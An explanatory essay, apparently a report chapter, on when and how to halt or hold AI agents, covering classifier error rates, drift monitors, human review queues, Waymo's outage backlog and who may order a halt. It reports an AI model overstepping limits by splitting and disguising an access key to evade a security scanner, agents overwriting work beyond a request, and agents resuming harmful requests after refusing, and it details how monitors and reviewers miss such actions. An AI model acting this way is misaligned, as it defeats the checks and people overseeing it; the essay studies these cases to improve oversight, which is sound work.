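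On 10,000 actions from employees' real work, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But using both checks also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% in a separate set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. That set contained only 52 actions, so the miss rates are rough.

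Both checks use the same user messages and the same record of the agent's actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work did not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. A third check with the same weakness would presumably make the same mistake.

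### Why repeated checks raise more false alarms

If errors are independent, a monitor that raises a false alarm in 1% of safe hours has a 21% chance of raising at least one in a day and an 82% chance in a week. A company that reports a 1% false-alarm rate should therefore also say what the 1% is a percentage of.

The same calculation applies to Anthropic's classifier. At a 0.4% error rate, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, again assuming independence. If each block ended the session, long tasks would often fail. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and can try something safer. The system stops the agent and calls a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. In automated runs, with nobody to ask, it ends the program at that point.

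Errors can also cluster, in which case multiplying the error rate for a single action gives the wrong rate for a whole episode. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs that an agent is about to leak information. Its flags tended to fall in the same episodes, so the error rate per action did not show how many episodes a halt would interrupt. A threshold suitable for halting whole episodes was much stricter than one suitable for sending single actions to a reviewer, and it caught only 26% of the leaking episodes by their first leak. The looser threshold caught far more.

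Repeated checks on accumulating data cause a related problem. Suppose the company tests every week whether the agent's error rate has risen since it went into service, using all the data so far. Chance fluctuations will sometimes make a stable agent look worse, and each test is another opportunity for a false alarm that triggers a halt. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, five equally spaced tests have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. It would be 23% if the tests were independent, but each one reuses the earlier data.

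Clinical trials face this problem when researchers want to stop early because a new treatment clearly works. Before the trial begins, the researchers plan interim analyses, or "looks", and set a stopping boundary for each. The boundaries keep the total chance of a false positive below a fixed limit, however many of the planned looks take place.

The O'Brien-Fleming method, published in 1979, requires very strong evidence to stop a trial early and less evidence later. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives an example with three equally spaced looks at the data and a total false-positive limit of 2.5%. The researchers measure the treatment's advantage in standard errors, which reflect how much results vary by chance.

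| Look | Advantage needed to stop | Chance of this advantage at that look if the treatment has no effect | Share of the 2.5% used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 standard errors | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.45 standard errors | 0.71% | 0.69% |
| 3 | 2.00 standard errors | 2.25% | 1.78% |

The values in the last column are slightly smaller than those in the one before it because some of the trials that would cross a later boundary have already stopped. With this protection, the trial needs at most 1.6% more participants than one with a single analysis. If the treatment works as well as expected, the trial has a 59% chance of stopping by the second look.

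O'Brien and Fleming's original method assumes that researchers know in advance how many looks there will be and when. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, is more flexible. Researchers decide how much of the permitted error, called alpha, to use at each stage and derive the boundaries from that, as SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure* explains. A company could use this approach if it reviews its agent at irregular intervals, for example after each software update.

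Two features of trials don't suit deployed agents well. Reluctance to stop early makes sense in a trial because the first results come from few patients. If a faulty agent can do serious damage in its first week, the company may want to use more of its error budget early, even though this means more needless halts. Trials also end, while an agent may run for years. The company could renew the budget every quarter, but a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter means about a 19% chance of at least one over a year.

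Whatever boundaries the company chooses, it should write them down before it sees the data. Otherwise a manager who dislikes the agent can keep testing until it has a bad week, and one who likes it can keep delaying a halt by asking for more data.

### Slow drift

Some hazards develop so gradually that no single step justifies a halt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access key. The model then split the key in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole key. Each step could look acceptable when checked alone.

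The company can detect a small numerical change by adding up deviations over time. In another invented example, the invoice agent normally mismatches two invoices a day, and the company investigates any day with eight. If an update raises the usual figure to five, it may be a long time before a day reaches eight. The company could instead keep a running total of each day's mismatches minus three, resetting it to zero whenever it would become negative, and investigate when the total reaches ten. At five mismatches a day, that would happen on the fifth day. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum. The company must measure deviations from a fixed starting point, because if it only compares each week with the last, it may never notice the change.

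Adding up errors does not help when the danger lies in a particular sequence of actions. An agent may have good reasons to read a customer file and to send an email, but sending the email after reading the file may leak the customer's data. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, built a monitor for such sequences. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn this record into one of five risk levels: "safe", "mild", "elevated", "critical" or "violated".

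In one study, an agent based on Claude Sonnet worked through 40 simulated office and programming tasks, producing 357 recorded runs. The study used 285 of these to estimate how often agents moved from one risk level to another at each step, separately for four kinds of task. These estimates define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Repeatedly multiplying the table of one-step probabilities by itself gives the chance of a violation within any number of steps. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every level.

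The monitor intervenes when this probability passes a threshold. In the remaining 72 runs, it caught 36 of the 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 53% of violations and flagged 38% of the safe runs. Perez cites the monitor's result as evidence that drift is detectable.

However, the type of task may explain most of this success. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. Dhodapkar and Pishori split the data so that the test runs had about the same mix. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task would therefore probably also have caught 36 of the 38 violations, with the same 4 false alarms. The test does not show that the monitor can distinguish a dangerous run from a safe one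 of the same type.

The labels are also crude. The monitor detects that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed the sensitive parts first, so some of the "violations" may have been harmless. All the tasks were simulated, and only 19 additional runs used a different model. More than half of the test runs ended in a violation. If only 1 run in 1,000 did and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct. Such an alarm could justify holding the next email, but would rarely justify a halt.

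OpenAI responded to its own incident with a monitor that reviews each session as a whole. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved, and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, but says that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

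A monitor for drift should track what the agent does rather than what it says it will do. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses "safety drift" for a different pattern, in which an agent refuses a harmful request but later begins to carry it out, often starting with harmless-looking steps such as inspecting files. A monitor that stopped checking after the refusal would miss this.

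### When people explain an alarm away

An accurate alarm doesn't help if the people who receive it misread it. Four workers died at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, on November 15, 2014, after a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic gas that smells of rotten cabbage. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board reconstructed the night in *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019).

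While trying to clear a blocked pipe, workers released small amounts of gas, which set off 32 alarms in the 17 hours before the accident. Staff attributed the alarms to the repair work. Around three in the morning, high pressure built up in another pipe. Staff assumed the usual cause, a build-up of mostly water. Somebody, probably the shift supervisor, opened the valves to drain it, and liquid methyl mercaptan poured out.

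Between 3:24 and 3:26, three gas detectors in the building triggered alarms in the control room. The operator acknowledged them but was concentrating on the pressure, and he later did not remember them. The control room staff did not understand how serious the release was until about 40 minutes after it started. Two of the dead had gone into the building to help their colleagues.

Real gas leaks had set off the 32 earlier alarms, but nothing terrible followed, so the staff came to treat the alarms and the smell as normal. A less sensitive detector would not have solved this, because DuPont had already set the alarms at 25 parts per million, two and a half times the legal exposure limit. That was also the top of the detectors' range, so they could not distinguish a modest leak from a deadly one. The alarms appeared only in the control room, where they could not warn anyone about to enter the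 building.

The plant's emergency manual required staff to respond to a gas alarm from a leak by notifying a shift supervisor, sounding an alarm across the plant and wearing breathing apparatus while trying to stop the leak. However, following this procedure for each of the 32 alarms would have repeatedly interrupted the repair, and the supervisor on duty that night was inside the building.

When planned work is likely to set off alarms, somebody should decide beforehand which alarms will still require a halt. DuPont, for example, could have ordered everyone out whenever several detectors went off within minutes of each other, whatever work was in progress. The invoice company would face a similar situation if it moved its supplier records to a new system and hundreds of familiar accounts looked new. The clerks would soon stop taking the alarms seriously and could miss a thief's account.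 Before the move, the director could list the accounts she expects to trigger an alarm and have the bank hold payments to any other account that does.

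## Holding actions for human review

A hold is less disruptive than a halt, but someone has to review the held action carefully and in time. If a company holds too many actions, its agent will spend its time waiting for reviewers, who will approve actions they have not read.

### Before, during or after the action

A reviewer can examine an action before it takes effect, interrupt it while it is under way, or check it afterwards. The choice depends on how fast the harm arrives and whether anyone can undo it. For the invoice agent, it might look like this:

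| Action | How fast a mistake does harm | Can anyone undo it? | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an invoice with a delivery note | Over days | Yes | Afterwards, on a sample |
| Emailing 300 suppliers over an hour | With each email | Only by apologising | During, with someone watching |
| Queueing a payment for midnight | At midnight | Yes, until then | Any time before midnight |
| Paying a new account instantly | At once | Rarely | Before |

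Only reviewing an action before it happens can prevent harm that is both immediate and irreversible, but this also delays every harmless action under review. Letting a person interrupt the system delays nothing unless they step in, but they need time to notice the problem and react. Perez describes an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. A stop button would not help the owner, and unwinding the trades would be slow, costly and incomplete.

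Few actions seem to need human review beforehand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model, Claude, to classify nearly a million tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent. Claude judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. If the figure is roughly right, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about eight reviewed beforehand, which one person could manage.

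People who use agents a lot tend to move from approving actions to interrupting them. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, newcomers let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was above 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and its next stop.)

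Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of interest. That is plausible, but most interruptions probably had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Half of all turns also last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to catch a bad command.

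The agent can also stop to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may not ask when it should.

### When nobody answers

Every hold needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer stays silent. The action can stay held, go ahead or lapse.

London's Metropolitan Railway had such a rule in 1898. When a train broke down, its guard walked back at least three-quarters of a mile and clipped detonators to the rail, small charges that exploded under the wheels of the next train. A driver who heard the explosion had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If he received no further signal, the rule book required him to treat its absence as "equal to the exhibition of a Danger Signal", as Perez reports.

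The rule made sense because the explosion had given the driver a reason to expect an obstruction, and the silence was no evidence that the track was clear. The guard might have been injured or out of sight. Waiting delayed the train by a few minutes, while a wrong guess could cause a collision. Similarly, if a clerk calls a supplier to check a payment to an unfamiliar account and nobody answers, she knows no more than she did before the call, so the payment should stay on hold.

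Actions should go ahead by default, without waiting for review, when waiting is more dangerous than acting. When a passenger pulls the alarm between stations on a current British train, the train keeps going while the driver decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. The same reasoning applies to protective actions in software. If an agent tries to block a suspicious login at three in the morning, holding the block until the office opens at nine would give the intruder six more hours. The block should go ahead, and a reviewer can reverse it when the office opens.

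Cancelling suits requests that go out of date. Suppose an agent asks to buy steel at that day's price. If the price has changed by the next day, a reviewer who approves the request is approving a different purchase from the one the agent proposed. Cancelling also clears the queue, but legitimate work may be lost unless somebody is told, and an agent that resubmits each cancelled request will fill the queue again.

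A company can combine these defaults. It might hold a payment for four hours, then pass it to a second reviewer, and cancel it at the end of the next day if it is still unapproved. It should avoid releasing payments automatically after a deadline, since a thief could then get a payment through by keeping the clerks busy until the deadline passed.

The person who raised the alarm also needs an answer. In 2013, an electrical fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked, as Perez points out, but nobody told the passengers. Likewise, a supplier whose payment is on hold should hear that a review is under way and when to expect a decision. Otherwise it may send the invoice again and create another case.

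### How holds become stoppages

Suppose a reviewer can handle *m* cases an hour and *a* new cases arrive in an average hour. The average time from a case's arrival to the decision, in hours, is

*W* = 1/(*m* − *a*).

In this invented example, the reviewer handles 12 cases an hour, so each takes five minutes of work on average.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average number of undecided cases | Average time to a decision |
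|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 3 | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 11 | 60 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 23 | 2 hours |

Raising arrivals from 9 to 11 cases an hour triples the time to a decision. Cases arrive unevenly, and a reviewer cannot use a quiet spell to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. The busier she is on average, the less spare time she has to clear the backlog after a busy spell.

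To derive the formula, let *p*ₙ be the share of time with exactly *n* undecided cases. Over a long period, the number must rise from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it falls back, so *a* × *p*ₙ = *m* × *p*ₙ₊₁. Each share is therefore *a*/*m* times the one before it, and the average number of undecided cases is *a*/(*m* − *a*). That average must also equal *a* × *W*, because *a* cases arrive each hour and each stays for *W* hours. Dividing by *a* gives *W* = 1/(*m* − *a*).

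The formula assumes one reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival and never tires. Cases must arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and nobody may withdraw one. Review times must follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average at 11 arrivals an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60. *a* must be smaller than *m*, or the queue grows without limit.

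Even when these assumptions hold, some cases take much longer than the average. At 11 arrivals an hour, 37% of cases take more than an hour and 14% take more than two.

A short surge can cause trouble for much longer than it lasts. Suppose 30 cases arrive in one hour, after which arrivals return to 9. The reviewer handles 12 in the first hour, which leaves 18 extra cases. She then gains on the queue by only three cases an hour, so she needs six hours to clear it. The surge brought just 21 more cases than usual, but all 84 cases that arrive during those seven hours wait an extra 45 minutes on average. (This calculation uses average rates only, since the formula does not apply while arrivals exceed capacity.)

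How much such delays matter depends on whether the agent can do other work while it waits. The invoice agent can process other invoices, so an hour's hold on one payment does little damage. An agent that needs an answer before its next step has in effect stopped until the answer comes, although nobody ordered a halt. If its task requires ten approvals in a row, it waits a total of 3 hours and 20 minutes at 9 arrivals an hour, and 10 hours at 11.

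### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars stood still while they waited.

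Waymo employees told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had coped early in the outage, but that requests increasingly overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening. According to The Voice of San Francisco, just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The company had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo kept the service running at first because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and because the power company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. It suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed them in most areas the next day.

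In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Somebody had to fetch the car in the rest, which numbered at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

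The delays were still dangerous. SFCTA reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The city had trouble reaching the company when it most needed cars moved, and Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests.

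The queue formula would have underestimated the problem because the requests were not independent. A single power cut caused them, and some stalled cars then blocked others. According to a comment from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. A worker who took requests in order of arrival could approve a crossing for a car that had no room to move.

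Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and that it was now adapting them to a larger fleet. Its main change was to reduce the number of requests. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting confirmation. It also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. At the hearing, it declined to disclose how many cars there were for each remote worker or when it would have more capacity.

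Changing the default should prevent the same backlog from happening again, but it removes a human check when traffic is most confused. The 7,000 successful crossings are only partly reassuring, because they include an unstated number that a person had confirmed. The change also covers only a situation Waymo has already encountered. In an earthquake, remote staff would face different questions, perhaps from every car at once. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, argues that the federal government should require backup remote staff for such failures.

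ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked in July 2026 for statewide standards for driverless cars in emergencies and at major events, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July. The December fix was for dark traffic lights rather than holiday crowds, so the gridlock does not mean that it failed.

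### Whether reviewers notice the danger

A hold delays actions without protecting anyone if the reviewer approves everything, however quickly they answer. Either approval fatigue or automation bias can cause this. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a proposal because a machine made it, even when other evidence contradicts it.

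Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests to run a command or change a file, up from 93% in an earlier account. This rate alone does not prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which is more telling. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is a different judgment from spotting a dangerous command.

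Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with the agent on programming tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, which can review requests in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

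Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, though it could also partly reflect differences between people, because somebody who clicks quickly reaches the fiftieth request sooner. Fatigue does not explain why testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Part of the reason may be automation bias, and part may be that the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose.

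The results also suggest that a tired human adds little to an automatic check. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company that counts human approval as a second, independent safeguard may therefore get little extra protection from it.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published the experiment to justify making the classifier the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands and does not report how often either side refused harmless ones. It also concerns routine requests to programmers, so it is weak evidence about a clerk whose job is to telephone suppliers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

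Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

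People also switch off approval requests when they get too many. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the requests or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests disabled. A looser rule may therefore protect users better than a strict one if they are less likely to bypass it.

A backlog makes careless approval more tempting. If the reviewer spent two minutes on each case instead of five, she could handle 30 an hour instead of 12 and clear the queue. Her manager would see faster decisions and might congratulate her. He wouldn't know whether she was still telephoning suppliers unless he also checked how she reached her decisions.

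### Reducing the load

A company can ask its reviewers fewer questions or increase their capacity. The table shows how five remedies affect the invented queue, where, before any changes, 11 cases arrive each hour and wait an average of 60 minutes for a decision. The limit per source is applied to the surge of 30 cases instead.

| Remedy | Effect on the queue | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling: hold a random half of the cases | 9 minutes | Half of the bad payments go out unseen |
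| Risk tiers: release 7 small payments an hour and hold the other 4 | 7.5 minutes | Small thefts get through |
| Batching: collect cases for an hour and settle each supplier's together | Fewer calls, but an extra 30 minutes on average before review begins | One mistaken approval releases several payments |
| Reserve reviewers: add a second person | About 6 minutes | Each is idle for more than half the time |
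| Limit per source: admit 3 of the 21 cases that came from one sender | No backlog after the surge | Honest payments from that sender wait longer |

Risk tiers usually give the most protection for the effort, provided the company can tell which actions are harmless. Anthropic bases its tiers largely on what an action can change. Claude Code may read files freely and edit those inside the project, where a record of earlier versions lets the user undo a mistake. Most other actions go to the classifier. Tiers based on payment size are easier to exploit, because a thief who learns that the company holds payments above £200 can send ten invoices for £190.

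Sampling helps with this weakness. If a clerk checks a random fifth of the small payments, she has an 89% chance of examining at least one of the thief's ten invoices. The check may come too late to save the money already paid, but it can expose the pattern before the thief sends fifty more invoices. A one-in-five chance of review is inadequate for a single large payment.

Batching may also make reviewers more attentive if it gives them something worth thinking about. A programmer who approves one plan instead of forty commands has a reason to read it, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that many do. But the approval must cover only the steps in the plan. If the approved plan is to "tidy the supplier records" and the agent then proposes to delete the old ones, it needs to ask again.

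Reserve reviewers are the most direct way to handle a surge. In the earlier example, a second reviewer who joined after the first hour would help clear the 18 extra cases in 72 minutes instead of six hours. If they started at the beginning of the surge, the backlog would reach only six cases, which the pair would clear in 24 minutes. The company must pay reserve reviewers to be available and give them regular practice. They should also work somewhere the same emergency is unlikely to reach. A San Francisco supervisor criticised Waymo's reliance on staff in the Philippines, but the power cut could not affect the electricity supply there.

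Extra staff would also let reviewers take turns before their attention fades. Anthropic measured a drop after 50 requests, which a clerk handling 12 cases an hour would reach in just over four hours. That finding may not apply to slower, more varied work like hers, but half a day is a reasonable first guess for when to relieve her.

A limit on how many cases each source can have in review keeps one faulty rule or one sender, including someone who floods the reviewers on purpose, from delaying everybody else. Cases above the limit should stay held. If the company released them, a thief could send three invoices to fill the quota and have the rest paid without review. A reviewer should treat the unusual number as a single case, since one telephone call to the supplier may settle all 21.

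## Deciding who may order a halt

Strong evidence does little good if the person who has it cannot act on it. At the invoice company, the warehouse worker and the clerks may notice a problem first, but the finance director and the provider hold the controls. The company must decide who may stop the agent alone and who must first convince someone else.

### Four ways to allocate authority

| Arrangement | Example | Where it works best | Main weakness |
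|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone present may halt | Escalator button | The hazard is obvious and stopping is fairly safe | Pranks, and halts by people who don't know what else depends on the system |
| Anyone may raise an alarm, and a trained operator decides | Train alarm between stations | A sudden stop can be dangerous | The operator may misunderstand the alarm or fail to answer it |
| One named officer decides | The finance director | Somebody must weigh the costs and answer for the result | She may be asleep, or have a stake in the outcome |
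| Several people must agree | A committee of managers | There is time to confer, and a needless halt would do great damage | Slow, and one absent member can block a halt |

A company can set different rules for different kinds of halt. The British passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform but only alerts the driver between stations, so passengers have less authority where a stop is more dangerous. Similarly, any clerk could suspend the invoice agent's midnight queue, because the company can release the payments again before midnight, but only the director could end the program in the middle of a batch.

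Alarms that anyone can use attract some misuse. Perez reports that Greater Anglia, a British train operator, recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. A railway can tolerate this nuisance in exchange for hearing about real emergencies.

California adopted a similar division of authority for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. Its rule guarantees every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. Under US federal law, "qualified operators" carry out emergency shutdowns, while other workers may only refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, which protects them but leaves the plant running.

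The operator's guarantee may matter more than the employee's, because a shutdown is expensive and an operator who needed a manager's permission might have to argue for it while the danger grew. The invoice company could do the same by letting any employee recommend a halt and training one clerk on each shift to order it.

Authority to order a halt can also go to the people most likely to see the hazard. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules required drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen to carry detonators on duty, and allowed all of them to stop a train. They had the training and equipment to do so, and did not have to find a superior first.

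Requiring several people to agree makes a quick halt much less likely. Suppose the company can reach any given manager within ten minutes 90% of the time. If any one of three managers may order a halt, the company can reach at least one in that time 99.9% of the time. If all three must agree, it can reach them all only 73% of the time, and any of them may still refuse. These figures assume that the managers' absences are unrelated, which is unlikely during holidays such as Christmas, when several may be away at once.

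Joint decisions can still make sense for a very disruptive halt, such as withdrawing a model that many hospitals use. Even then, one person should be able to order a narrow hold while the others confer.

### When an alarm gets no visible answer

In 2013, passengers at Holland Park stopped their train before climbing onto the track. The first of many alarms halted it as it left the station, according to the *Rail Accident Report* (2014) by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. But the passengers needed the driver to open the doors, and the driver did not know a fault was producing smoke, BBC News reports in *'Potential for injuries' in Tube evacuation*. Four minutes passed before the driver opened the doors that were still alongside the platform, according to the official summary reprinted in Paradies (2014), *Monday Accident & Lessons Learned*.

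The passengers knew about the smoke but could not open the doors, and the driver who could open them did not know about it. If an alarm signals only that something is wrong, the operator has to work out the rest. A clerk who raises an alarm about the invoice agent should be able to say what she saw, and the reply should name the person dealing with it.

London Underground reviewed the alarm's design after the incident, as investigators had recommended, but proposed no further action, according to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*. Ten years later, smoke entered a train leaving Clapham Common. An alarm stopped the train with four cars beside the platform and two in the tunnel, and the doors stayed closed. About 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out, according to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024). RAIB found that staff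 lacked the procedures and training to handle passengers whose fear was rising quickly, and that London Underground may not have retained what it learned at Holland Park.

A company can prepare for an unanswered alarm by letting the authority to order a halt pass to someone else. For example, if the trained clerk does not respond within five minutes, the person who raised the alarm could suspend the payment queue herself. This gives the clerk a reason to answer and limits the harm if nobody is at the desk.

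### One person to halt, several to restart

Many designs could reasonably let one person halt a system but require several people to approve a restart. During an emergency there may be no time to consult anyone, and a mistaken halt usually does less harm than letting the hazard continue. Once the system is in a safe state, there is time to consult, and the main danger is restarting too soon because the backlog is growing. Requiring several approvals also prevents a thief's accomplice from quietly switching the agent back on.

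California considered a version of this for companion chatbots in the PAUSE Act, a bill that did not become law. It would have required a chatbot to stop replying after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, and to resume only after a human moderator reviewed the situation. The moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, so, as Perez notes, the decision would have remained inside the company.

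The objection is that this asymmetry makes stalling easy. An employee who dislikes the agent can halt it in seconds, and the company then needs several signatures to restart it. If he is also one of the people who must sign, he can keep it off indefinitely by refusing.

How serious this is depends on how many approvals a restart needs. In this invented example, three managers vote independently. Each refuses to restart a safe system 10% of the time and approves restarting an unsafe one 20% of the time. The last column replaces one of them with a manager who always refuses.

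| Approvals needed | Unsafe system restarts | Safe system stays off | Safe system stays off if one manager is stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 49% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Two of three | 10% | 2.8% | 19% |
| Three of three | 0.8% | 27% | 100% |

Requiring all three to agree gives the best protection against an unsafe restart but lets any one of them block a safe restart. If two votes are enough, a manager who wants to stall can succeed only if one of the others makes a mistake. The company can do better by replacing him for that vote, which brings the figure back to 2.8%.

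The objection is therefore a good reason not to give the person who ordered the halt a veto over the restart. It is a weaker reason to make halting harder, because most of the harm from stalling comes from how long the system stays off. A halt ordered by one person could also lapse after a few hours unless a second person confirms it, provided someone is certain to look at the evidence before it lapses.

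### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out what stops harmful AI systems in practice. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his categories and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400.

For each incident, both models read up to eight reports without seeing each other's answers. They recorded what had halted the system, if anything, and whether a halt would have been possible. Where their answers differed, Perez either decided the case himself or applied rules he had registered beforehand. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

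In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing halted the system. The other 241 halts came about as follows:

| What halted the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

The automatic cut-off, the closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, was the least common type, at 13% of cases. People and institutions decided the other 87%, so a company that installs a good switch still has to work out who may order a halt in most cases.

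The 80% figure is weak evidence of how often halts fail in general, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a halt that prevents harm rarely makes the news. Perez also doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a halt. For example, a Californian shopping mall took its security robots off patrol within days of one running into a small child in 2016, but Perez counts the incident as one without a halt.

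In 340 of the 972 incidents without a halt, somebody could have used one but didn't. In the other 632, a halt was possible but something needed for it was missing, which Perez classified as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and as technology in 126. He did not classify a halt as impossible in any incident.

"Missing authority" includes cases where the owner could have switched off its own system but nobody else had the power to make it do so. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else halted it. The 506 cases are therefore better evidence that outsiders lack power over owners than that companies forget to authorise their own staff.

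The classification is also uncertain, because the two models agreed on whether a halt was feasible in only 60% of incidents. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models often disagreed about whether a halt was available but unused or merely possible, which is hard to judge when an owner can stop its system but has no duty to. Perez assigned many of these contested cases to the "available" group, which works against his argument, so he thinks 632 is more likely to be too low than too high.

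The split between authority and technology depends more heavily on Perez's choices. One of his rules classified harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as gaps in legal authority. When he reversed the 78 cases in which he had used this rule to settle a disagreement, the legal share fell from 80% to as low as 68%. But both models had also cited the rule in their reasons for 249 of the 506 cases, and counting all of those as technical would reduce the legal share to about 41%. That assumption is extreme but not absurd, since nobody can yet screen such content reliably before it spreads.

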